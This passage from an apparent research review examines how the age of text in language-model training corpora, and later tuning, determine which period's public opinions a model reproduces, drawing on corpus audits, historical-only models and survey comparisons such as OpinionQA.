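which is the extra error that comes from training on the wrong year. It grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it was larger when the training text was older than the test text. If every dump consisted mainly of the same old pages, the training year would hardly have mattered. Crawl dates therefore say something about the age of text, even though they are too late for many individual documents.

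Some of the change, however, comes from how Common Crawl collected pages rather than from what people wrote. In 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora, after Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The growing share of scientific writing in Google Books similarly made changes in the collection look like changes in what people wrote.

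### Machine-written text

Web corpora contained machine-generated text before chat assistants existed. Dodge and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine. The researchers predicted that the proportion of machine-generated text on the web would rise.

Thomas and colleagues used a detector to estimate the probability that programs wrote documents in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The average probability was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions typical of chat assistants, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. DCLM-Baseline ends too early to show the effect.

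This is good evidence that machine-written text has increased, but the detector's average isn't a reliable estimate of how much there is. Detectors make mistakes, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. Thomas and colleagues note that the other changes in the corpora began well before 2022, so machine-written text can't explain all of them.

Machine-written text makes the opinions in a corpus harder to date because they may be older than the text itself. A model that writes an article in 2025 may have learned from text that ends in 2023 and from raters who worked in 2024. Including the article in a corpus adds a page dated 2025 but perhaps no new evidence of what anybody thought that year.

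### Books and archives

Web corpora contain little text first published online before the mid-1990s. Older writing enters these corpora when someone digitises it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained from scratch on historical Polish, indicates how much text such projects have gathered. Its own corpus holds 3.1 billion words from before 1918. The developers of TypewriterLM used 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and those of Ranke-4B used 80 billion tokens for models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

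These are large libraries, but they would be small parts of a modern corpus. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens would make up less than 2 percent of the total if added to the 2.9 trillion in *TiC-LM*. They equal less than 0.4 percent of the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Ali and colleagues put at 15 trillion tokens. If added to C4, the same books would have made up about a quarter of the total. These percentages are only a rough guide because historical projects don't collect everything that survives, but they suggest that very old books now have less weight than they could have had in 2019.

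Training text is probably scarcest for the middle of the twentieth century. Copyright restricts the use of text from 1931 onward, and the Internet Archive's record of the web starts in 1996. The years in between include the first two decades of the General Social Survey. Academic papers, patents, digitised newspapers and copyrighted books cover part of the gap. For example, The Pile and RedPajama both include Books3, a book collection whose longest document is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences. But much of what a model learns about attitudes in that period may come from later writers, who often describe old opinions in order to disagree with them.

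The table below lists the audits' findings. No two of the dating methods are equivalent, so a corpus with later dates doesn't necessarily contain newer text.

| Text | Basis for the date | Span | Share by period, or nearest available figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | First-archived date of a sample of web addresses | Up to April 2019 | 92% from 2011–2019, 8% earlier |
| RedPajama and OSCAR | First-archived date or date of entry into the corpus, whichever is earlier | Up to 2023 | Mostly from the five years before September 2023 |
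| S2ORC and peS2o | Creation dates in the papers' records | Pre-internet years onward | A noticeable share from before the internet |
| Wikipedia pages in RedPajama | Closest monthly version | 2016–2023 | Over 80% from before 2023 |
| Teuken's 60 dumps | Crawl date | 2014–2023 | 8 dumps from 2014–2017, 52 from 2018–2023 |
| *TiC-LM* | Month of the dump's release | May 2013–July 2024 | 2.9 trillion tokens over 114 dumps |
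| FineWeb-Edu | Crawl year | 2013–2025 | Machine-written text rises after 2022 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Crawl year | 2013–2022 | Number of websites triples in 2017 |
| Nemotron-CC v1 | Crawl year | 2013–2024 | Machine-written text rises after 2022 |
| TypewriterLM's corpus | Limited to text from before 1913 | Before 1913 | 54 billion tokens, all from before 1913 |

### How processing changes the mix

Before training, developers filter raw dumps, remove duplicates and repeat the sources they value. Each of these choices can make a corpus older or younger.

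Repeated crawling gives older pages more weight in a corpus. Suppose people publish the same number of web pages every year from 2013 to 2024, no page ever disappears, and a crawler copies everything once a year. A page from 2013 is in the corpus twelve times and a page from 2024 only once. The average crawl year of the copies is 2020.3, but the average year of writing is 2016.7. Keeping only one copy of each page raises the average year of writing to 2018.5. Real pages disappear, so the effect is probably smaller in practice, but duplication is common. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates.

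Removing duplicates can also make the text in a corpus older. Cheng and colleagues compared models trained on the Pile with models trained on a deduplicated version. Deduplication removed the extra copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, which the Pile's creators had added on purpose, but left older versions from Common Crawl that differed slightly from one another. This moved the effective cutoff earlier.

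The effect of quality filters on the age of the text is less clear. Developers often score pages with a classifier and keep those that score highest. Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed from one crawl year to the next, and they conclude that filtering doesn't explain the trends in the text. But both corpora contain only pages that had already passed a filter. A filter could reject half the pages from 2014 and a tenth of those from 2022, and the remaining pages might still have similar average scores. Measuring the effect would require comparing the dates of pages before and after filtering.

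Filters can also remove text on particular subjects. C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of terms they considered obscene or otherwise bad. Dodge and colleagues estimate that this rule cut the corpus by about 21 percent, from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ people. C4's remaining text on same-sex relations may therefore have a different mix of ages from the corpus as a whole.

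Some developers now use models to rewrite web pages as additional training text. A page written in 2012 gets new wording and a new date when it is rewritten, but it may keep its old opinions. Thomas and colleagues left the synthetic and translated parts of Nemotron-CC out of their analysis, so their results don't show how rewriting affects the age of a corpus.

Thomas and colleagues observe that developers tune their training mixtures for subject and quality without directly considering the age of the text, and argue that they should consider it. In their experiments, models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's web text better than models trained on everything up to the same cutoff. Recent data gave no clear advantage on physics, mathematics and other papers from a research archive. They recommend sampling old text less often but not discarding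 it. If developers follow that advice, the text in future corpora will be newer than the crawl dates alone would suggest.

### Commercial models

Developers who keep their training data secret commonly state a cutoff date, but none appears to publish a breakdown of its corpus by date of writing. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Open projects disclose more, but the only dates they give are often crawl dates, as Ali and colleagues do for Teuken. Thomas and colleagues used the first version of Nemotron-CC because the second has no date field.

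The Wikipedia test doesn't require the corpus, so outsiders can apply it to any model that lets them read its token probabilities. Cheng and colleagues tried it on Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, whose developers had released the models but not the training data. Mistral and Llama 2 had effective cutoffs for Wikipedia much earlier than their release dates suggest, while Gemma's was later, at roughly 2021. They describe these results as speculative because they couldn't check them against the training data.

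## How a mixture of decades becomes one answer

A base model's training corpus contains different periods' answers to the same question, and training combines them into one set of probabilities. A period's influence on the answer to a particular question can be very different from its share of the text, so even a full breakdown of the corpus by date of writing wouldn't show which year's opinions the model reproduces.

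### A weighted sum over periods

The simplest account treats the model's answer as an average of the answers typical of each period:

P(answer | question) = sum over periods t of P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

The vertical bar means "given". P(t | question) is the weight of period t, meaning the probability, given the question, that the text comes from that period. P(answer | question, t) is how often text from that period continues such a question with that answer.

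Training pushes a network to predict the next token as well as possible. When a passage could have been written in either 1995 or 2020, the best prediction gives some probability to the continuations typical of each year. A network can learn to do this without storing the decades separately. Real networks only approximate the best prediction, so the formula is an idealisation.

The following figures are invented to show how a corpus that reaches into the 2020s could produce a base model that approves of same-sex relations about half the time.

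| Period | Weight | Approval in that period's text | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2000s | 15% | 35% | 5.3 |
| 2010s | 45% | 50% | 22.5 |
| 2020s | 35% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Total | 100% | | about 50 |

In the General Social Survey, acceptance was 42 percent in 2010 and 57 percent in 2018, so 50 percent corresponds to roughly 2014. The model lags several years behind the newest text even though 80 percent of the weight is on text from 2010 or later. Very old text contributes little to this lag, since removing everything from before 2000 and rescaling the other weights raises the total by less than two points. The total is about 12 points below the approval in text from the 2020s. Text from the 2010s accounts for nearly half of that gap, and text from the 2000s for about a third.

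The approval figures in the table are shares of discourse, so if the people who wrote in each period were more accepting than the public, the model would appear to match a later year.

A mixture can also match a year's average answer without matching how people's answers were distributed that year. Suppose that on a five-step scale everyone chose step 2 in 1990, step 3 in 2005 and step 4 in 2020. A model that gives equal weight to text from 1990 and 2020 puts half its probability on step 2 and half on step 4. Its average is step 3, the same as in 2005, but it never chooses step 3, and its alignment score against 2005 is only 0.75. This hardly matters for the same-sex item, because few people ever chose the middle answers.

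The sum gives a percentage, but a user usually sees one answer. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more probable answer, so it approves every time at 51 percent approval and never at 49 percent. A small change in the weights can therefore make a model look like the public of a different era, even though its probabilities have barely changed.

### Why corpus shares are the wrong weights

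It is tempting to use each period's share of the corpus as its weight. By Bayes' rule, however, the weight also depends on how common the question's wording is in each period:

P(t | question) is proportional to P(t) × P(question | t)

Here P(t) is the period's share of the corpus, and P(question | t) is how likely text from that period is to contain the question. The second term can vary a lot for two reasons.

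One is style, because people who type a question today use today's vocabulary, which makes the question resemble recent web text even if it gives no date. Suppose its wording is twice as common per page in text from the 2010s as in earlier text, and four times as common in text from the 2020s. The four weights then become 2, 6, 36 and 56 percent, and approval rises from about 50 to about 55 percent.

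The other is when people discussed the issue. If a typical page from before 2000 were six times as likely to discuss the issue as a page from 2010 or later, and a page from the 2000s four times as likely, text from before 2010 would carry more than half the weight, and approval would be about 42 percent.

| Basis for the weights (invented figures) | Before 2000 | 2000s | 2010s | 2020s | Approval | Matching survey year |
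|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus shares alone | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% | 50% | about 2014 |
| Wording more common in recent text | 2% | 6% | 36% | 56% | 55% | about 2017 |
| Issue discussed mainly before 2010 | 18% | 35% | 26% | 21% | 42% | 2010 |

The corpus is the same in all three rows, but the matching years are seven years apart. A real question would usually involve both effects, which can shift the answer in opposite directions. NORC has kept the phrase "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" in its survey since 1973, and it may sound older than the way people now write about the subject, but lettered answer options may make the prompt look like an online quiz. Rewording a survey question could therefore change the era of the answer without changing what the question means.

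If the account is right, putting a date in the question should also change the weights. *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses dated questions to test how well models know attitudes in different countries and periods. One prompt asks how far most people in France agreed, during a stated period, that the public was too concerned about the environment and not concerned enough about jobs and prices. The most common survey answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. An undated version has no single correct answer, and a model that blends the two years could give either one. However, *ChronoCulture* asks about the public's opinion, so a model could do well on it and still give the same opinion of its own whatever the date.

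### Putting a date in the prompt

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether a date and a sample of old prose are enough to make a model write like someone from that period. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style. They provided one example in one version of the test and twenty in another. They then used a separate model, which they had trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009, to estimate a date for each continuation from its prose.

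The estimates for genuine passages clustered in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations clustered in the twenty-first. The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so additional examples didn't help. The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914, and its divergence from the genuine passages was only 0.006.

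This result doesn't fit the simple account well. Under that account, a paragraph of 1913 prose with the year attached should put nearly all the weight on text from around 1913, whatever its share of the corpus. GPT-4o may have seen too little text from that period to learn its style, or post-training may have given it a chat style that it keeps in almost any context. The next experiment makes the second explanation more likely. The researchers tuned a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on about two thousand pairs of passages and continuations from 1905 to 1914, and the tuned model's divergence was just 0.002. Two thousand passages are far too few to teach a model a period's prose from scratch, so the model could probably already produce the style, and the prompt failed to bring it out. The test doesn't show how an untuned base model would respond to the same prompt.

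Style is also easier to get right than attitudes. For a harder test, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. Some differences were factual. One passage described Alsace, then part of Germany, and another described beriberi, which people often blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. Other differences were in attitude, such as the racial generalisations common in descriptions of places outside Europe. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and passages, and always tested it on questions left out of its tuning.

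Three experts then judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 percent of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64 percent from GPT-4o and 80 percent from the tuned model. But they agreed with one another only moderately and found the task hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a plausible answer should be. In a second test, a new group of experts saw three model answers next to the original passage and tried to pick out the original. They picked the original 83 times out of 149 (56 percent), the tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. If the tuned model's answers had been as convincing as the originals, the experts would have picked each about equally often.

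Tuning on old text therefore brought answers much closer to the period than prompting did, but it didn't remove the influence of the present. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens also found that up to 20 percent of some models' answers contained disclaimers about what nobody yet knew in 1914, which only a model with later knowledge could write. *Time Machine Experiments* cites similar evidence from experiments in which models were told to act as if their knowledge ended earlier. The instruction did not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge was only causally related to the question. Modern opinions may be even harder to exclude this way, since a text can reflect modern attitudes without mentioning any modern event.

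### Further training on text from one period

A more direct way to test the link between text and opinion is to train copies of one model on text from different dates and compare their answers. The copies start out identical, so differences in their answers should come from the added text, apart from chance variation in training.

Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, did this with unusually precise dates. They collected 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users and divided those from November 2019 to June 2020 into 35 weeks, averaging about 385,000 tweets each. For each week they trained a separate adapter for the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's output while the model's own numbers stay fixed. They then asked each week's version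 of the model survey questions and read the answers from its token probabilities.

Ahnert and colleagues compared the model's answers with YouGov's weekly survey of how British adults had felt in the past week, which had between 1,890 and 2,081 respondents per week. The answers showed strong, statistically significant correlations with the survey for several emotions, but not all. The researchers also extracted answers about the National Health Service, Boris Johnson's performance as prime minister and approval of the government. The adapters were not trained on any survey results, so the correlations must have come from the tweets.

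A single week's text can thus shift a model's answers in the direction the public moved. But the period included the first COVID-19 lockdown, when moods changed faster and more visibly than views on most social issues do. As in the Supreme Court study, the correlations also don't measure whether the model's levels matched the public's.

The evidence over longer periods mostly concerns gender. *When More Data Is Not Enough* took BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words within a sentence, and further trained separate versions on English text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. It compared the associations in each version with a survey of gender attitudes and with the actual proportions of men and women in various occupations. The best match for a given decade's survey did not always come from text of that decade.

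The study also trained versions on growing collections that began with the 1950s and added one decade at a time up to the 2010s. These versions did not get steadily better at matching a 1950s survey as text was added. Their results resembled those of the single-decade versions, but they reflected major historical events later. A mixture should lag like this, because older text stays in the collection and delays the effect of newer text. The occupational results, by contrast, showed nearly the same pattern of matches whether the job figures came from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. Some of what a model learns about men and women may therefore be too stable across decades to show which era the model reflects.

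Text and survey answers can be only loosely related even when both come from the same decade. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues continued training four models on about 30.6 million words of American English from the 1990s. They measured whether each adjective on a list was closer to female words such as "she" or to male words such as "he" in a model's internal representation, then compared the results with a 1990 survey in which people rated adjectives as feminine or masculine. As a baseline, they trained Word2Vec, a much simpler method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, on the same text. Word2Vec's associations explained only about 10 percent of the variation in people's ratings. For occupations, which they compared with the 1990 census, the figure was 28 percent.

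All four models did worse than Word2Vec on the adjectives before the extra training. The training generally brought them closer to the survey results, but only BERT ended up doing better than Word2Vec on both tests. GPT-2, which predicts the next token as today's chat models do, improved least. These figures are only a rough guide, because the survey asked about stereotypes rather than moral or political views and all the models were small by current standards. Still, they give little reason to assume that a model trained on a decade's text will reproduce that decade's survey answers in detail.

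In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) used larger models and asked for something closer to ordinary writing. They assembled BookPAGE, a collection of 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s, with 64 to 97 books per decade. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on each decade separately, producing seven versions of each model. Every version completed each prompt 50 times, including "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and GPT-4 classified the people described.

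In answers about leadership roles, women appeared 8 percent of the time in the 1950s versions and 22 percent in the 2010s versions. Much of the increase came in the 1990s, when the share rose from 4 to 12 percent. References to same-sex relationships rose from none in the 1980s to 10 percent in the 2000s, and negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26 to 38 percent in the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the books' content rather than to each model's design or earlier training.

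The trend in same-sex relationships runs in the same direction as the General Social Survey, but the two percentages measure different things. A novel can include a gay couple to condemn it, and a sentence about a fiancé can leave out gay couples without expressing disapproval. Bestselling novels are also a narrow source, since their authors are mostly white, Christian and heterosexual, and more of them are men than women. Some of the changes may be partly noise, because among 50 completions a rise from 4 to 12 percent is a rise from two answers to six. BookPAGE gives good evidence that dated text changes a model's default assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions match the public's in that decade.

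In all these experiments, the text under study comes last in training, when text usually has a strong influence on a model's output. But when developers train a base model on all decades, they shuffle the text together. The experiments therefore show that dated text can shift a model's output, but not how much each decade influences a model trained on an ordinary corpus.

### Models trained only on old text

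The cleanest way to exclude the present is to train a model from scratch on old text. Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues (2021) released an early set of such models in *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English*, which were too small to hold a conversation. Talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM, introduced in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has 7.24 billion parameters, and nearly 98 percent of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library.

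Both projects mainly tested language skills and knowledge of events, and neither gave its model a public opinion survey. Luo and colleagues, for example, measured how well models predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models predicted the descriptions less well when the events came after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, did about equally well for every period. This shows that the cutoffs affect the models' knowledge, but it provides little evidence about their attitudes.

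The appendix of *Time Machine Experiments* comes closest to measuring opinions. It turned twelve moral questions, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, into unfinished sentences that the model had to complete with a verdict. For instance, a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money became a sentence about a wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both. The paper sampled 25 completions per sentence from Talkie and 25 from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, and recorded which side each model took most often.

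The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answers included a defence of the death penalty for murder and the claim that interracial marriages are unsuccessful. The researchers chose contested subjects, and picked some questions because public opinion on them had changed a lot, so ten out of twelve overstates how often their answers would conflict on moral questions in general. The models differ in size and training as well as in the age of their text.

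The comparison with polls is much less striking. On the eight Gallup questions, Talkie matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times. Coin flips would do at least that well about 36 percent of the time. Without abortion, where the old poll asked about specific cases and the sentence did not, the count is five out of seven. Scientific polling began after Talkie's cutoff, and the Gallup questions date from 1936 to 1969, so even a perfect model of opinion in 1930 could disagree with some of the results. The researchers treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its era. Talkie clearly produces older attitudes than GPT-5.5, but no measurement yet links those attitudes to a particular year or public.

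Talkie's completions about euthanasia and about hitting children who misbehave also fell on both sides. Writers before 1931 disagreed about these subjects too, so split answers aren't enough to show that a model is mixing periods. They could just as well reflect disagreement within a single period.

Old corpora also mix decades. In the *Chronologic* tests, Underwood and colleagues found that Talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a specified decade, and tended to sound more modern than a random passage from the nineteenth century. They don't find this surprising, because book publishing grew over the period and the later decades probably supply more of the training text. The weighted sum predicts the same tendency for any model whose corpus contains more text from the decades closer to its cutoff.

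Modern text can also get into a historical corpus, because scanned books contain later introductions and footnotes, and catalogues sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out such material, but Talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks could affect the model's opinions more than their size suggests, because a question in modern wording gives extra weight to modern text. In an invented example, 1 percent of a corpus is modern text with 62 percent approval, and the rest is old text with 5 percent approval. If the question's wording is 50 times as common in the modern part, that part gets about a third of the weight, and approval rises to 24 percent.

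Tuning such a model for conversation can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, to judge Talkie's responses. They acknowledge that this inevitably shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made up of words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but the passages that count as good answers are still chosen partly using a present-day model's ratings.

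The best existing models for dating opinions may be ones built for finance. Luo and colleagues describe families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, meant to keep a model from forecasting events it has already seen in training. Regular surveys cover these years, unlike the years Talkie covers. Asking each year's model the same-sex item would show directly whether its answers track public opinion, run ahead of it or fall behind.

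### Facts and opinions

*Set the Clock* (2024) finds a similar lag on factual questions, which models tend to answer with information from years before their cutoff. The weighted sum explains how this can happen. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each year between 2013 and 2022, and a new person took office at the start of 2021. The text from eight of the ten years names the predecessor. A model that weights each year equally and always picks the most likely name would give the predecessor's, even though it had trained on two years of text with the correct answer.

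If an opinion rose by 1.6 points a year over the same period, the equal-weight average would be about seven points below the public's level in 2022 and would match its level in 2017 or 2018. A user could easily notice that the outdated name is wrong. The outdated percentage is a plausible figure for an earlier year, and a user would need a survey to notice it.

Facts are probably more up to date than this example suggests, because writers often mark a fact as superseded, such as by calling someone a "former president", and attach dates to elections, prices and records. A model can learn from such text which answer is newer. Opinions rarely come with this information. A sermon from 1985 doesn't become false when the public changes its mind, and few later writers would cite it just to say it is out of date.

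A small amount of text can also teach a model a new fact. Talkie, for example, learned about Roosevelt's presidency from documents that a filter missed. Changing the balance of opinion usually takes much more text, because the model also learns from everything written on the subject before. Modern wording can partly compensate for having less new text, as in the invented leak above, but only if the question resembles the new text more than the old.

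Opinions could nevertheless be newer than facts in some models. If the people who write about an issue are well ahead of the public, what they wrote in 2015 may match public opinion in 2021, when a 2015 list of officials would be six years out of date. The year a model treats as the present can differ from both, since it depends on cues such as verb tense. The same training could therefore produce a model that treats 2023 as the present, names the officials of 2020, and expresses approval of same-sex relations at the 2014 rate.

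The gap is probably widest on issues that people no longer argue about. People start writing about a new office-holder as soon as the office changes hands, but they write less explicitly about an argument once it ends, so most of the direct statements in a corpus may date from the years of dispute. A request for a verdict resembles those statements more closely than it resembles later writing in which the outcome is taken for granted, so the model may give an older answer.

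## What changes between a base model and its tuned version

A base model that gives an outdated opinion on a settled question may stop doing so after post-training. Researchers can check by asking a model the same survey questions before and after post-training. These comparisons show that post-training changes the answers a great deal, but the surveys include few of the questions on which public opinion has changed fastest.

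### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew Research Center surveys regularly. The questions cover subjects from guns and privacy to health and personal relationships, and thousands of people answered each poll. Pew also records respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could compare each model with the whole public and with 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, classing four as base models and five as tuned on human feedback.

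The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Among OpenAI's tuned models, only the two newest, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The small text-ada-001 gave answers slightly closer to those of conservatives than liberals. AI21's tuned model resembled the base models.

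The table gives alignment scores by political ideology for one base and one tuned model from each company.

| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
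| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matches liberals less well than davinci does, although this result is commonly described as OpenAI's models moving toward liberals. Its score with liberals is 0.053 lower than davinci's, and its score with very conservative people is 0.111 lower. Liberals became its closest group because its match with every other group fell more. The developers published incomplete descriptions of these models, so davinci may not be the exact starting point of text-davinci-003, and j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning.

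The scores fell largely because the tuned model's answers were so lopsided. Preference tuning tends to concentrate probability on the favoured answer, and text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Real groups, including Democrats, disagree more than that. If a group splits 70 to 30 on a question with two options, a model that puts 99 percent on the group's preferred answer scores 0.71, while a model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.80.

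To separate which opinions a model favors from how much its answers vary, Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's spread of answers with something close to its most common answer. text-davinci-003 then matched liberals and moderates well on contentious topics. It had in effect learned the most common opinion in those groups and lost the disagreement within them.

### Why flat answers look moderate

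The even split in that example also raises the possibility that the base models looked moderate because they had hardly any preference between the options, rather than because they had learned what moderates think.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' answers are from those of 22 groups of Americans on about 500 OpinionQA questions. For reference, it includes a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. Smaller distances are better.

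| Source of the answers | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.170 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.153 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 |

The two Llama 2 models did only slightly better than the uniform guess. Judging by the size of their figures, Suh and colleagues appear to scale distances as OpinionQA does. If so, the uniform guess has an alignment score of about 0.82, which is in the same range as the scores of the OpinionQA base models, although the two studies used different sets of questions.

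The results for individual groups are consistent with this. Llama 2 7B's answers were 0.151 from those of moderates, 0.208 from those of very conservative people and 0.202 from those of very liberal people. The prompt told the model which group to answer for, but Suh and colleagues found that such labels did little to steer it, at least for levels of education. A model that gives nearly equal probability to every option, whichever group it is answering for, will be closest to the group that is most evenly divided, which may well be moderates. In OpinionQA, the base model with the highest score for every ideology and income group was ada, OpenAI's smallest, though it seems unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion.

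A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options can also be assigned a false date. On the same-sex item, a model that has no information about the subject would choose "not wrong at all" 50 percent of the time if the researcher offers two options, which matches the public's share in about 2014. With all four options, it would choose that answer 25 percent of the time, which matches the share in the late 1990s. A researcher who wants to date a base model therefore has to ask many questions and check that the model's answers vary across them as the public's do.

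Training a base model further can also bring its answers closer to the public's. Suh and colleagues trained the same models on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with answers broken down by group. They started from base models because earlier work had found that these predict the spread of people's answers better than instruction-tuned ones. They trained on 3,229 questions from Pew polls outside OpinionQA and tested on 133 from the General Social Survey. After training, the distance on OpinionQA fell to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B and 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. It also fell on the General Social Survey questions, from 0.206 to 0.121 for Llama 2 7B. Tuning can thus move a model toward the public or away from it, depending on what developers tune it on, and few chat assistants are tuned mainly to match survey results.

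### Ideology scores before and after tuning

Developers now often release a model's base and tuned versions together, which allows cleaner comparisons. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared three such pairs, from the Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B families. It used 46 policy questions from each of the 2022 and 2024 surveys of the Cooperative Election Study, which polls about 60,000 Americans around each national election. The questions covered issues including abortion, climate change, gun control, health care, immigration and policing.

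Principal component analysis was used to place people and models on one scale. This method finds the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most. In 2022 that sum accounted for 32 percent of the variation in people's answers, and it separated the parties well, with strong Democrats averaging −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Each version of each model answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first. Only its most frequent answer to each question counted toward its score.

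The base versions scored within about a point of respondents who identify with neither party, except Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 scale, between weak and strong Democrats. The tuned versions all scored near strong Democrats. Their scores were around −2.75 on the 2022 scale and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 scale, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53. Qwen's score changed most, by 3.4 points on the 2022 scale and 3.0 on the 2024 scale. Falcon's changed by 2.9 and 2.4, and Llama's by 1.0 and 1.6.

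The tuned versions moved left on this scale, so their most frequent answer must have switched sides on some questions. Giving the same answers more consistently would not change the score, because a model that goes from 55 percent "support" to 99 percent still has "support" as its most frequent answer.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how mixed each model's positions were, which gives a rough idea of how one-sided the answers became. They counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance. If a share L of the answers is liberal, the variance is

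4L(1 − L)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every answer is on the same side. The median voter's variance was about 0.79, which corresponds to taking one side on 73 percent of questions. The three base models were at least that mixed. The tuned versions fell to the level of strong partisans and of the finished models in the wider study, where the average was about 0.60. That corresponds to taking one side on roughly 82 percent of questions.

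From these results, Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it. The shift is convincing, since it appears in all three families and in both years. The base models' position near the centre is harder to interpret. They could have learned liberal answers on some issues and conservative ones on others, or they could have tended to agree with any proposal put to them.

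Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth pair of models, Mistral Nemo, because its base version picked the first option on every question. The other three base models usually gave the same answer whichever order the options came in, so they weren't just picking the first one, but they could still have favored the word "support".

The 2025 paper *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found preferences of that kind in 1,222 yes-or-no answers to political questions. It reports both the average probability of "yes" and how often "yes" was the more likely answer.

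| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Spread around the average | "Yes" more likely than "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 57.8% | ±23.3 | 65% of answers |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 44.4% | ±38.0 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, base | 55.2% | ±9.0 | 70% |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 50.4% | ±41.0 | 53% |

The average for the 70B base model suggests near indifference, but its top answer was "yes" 70 percent of the time. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to everything.

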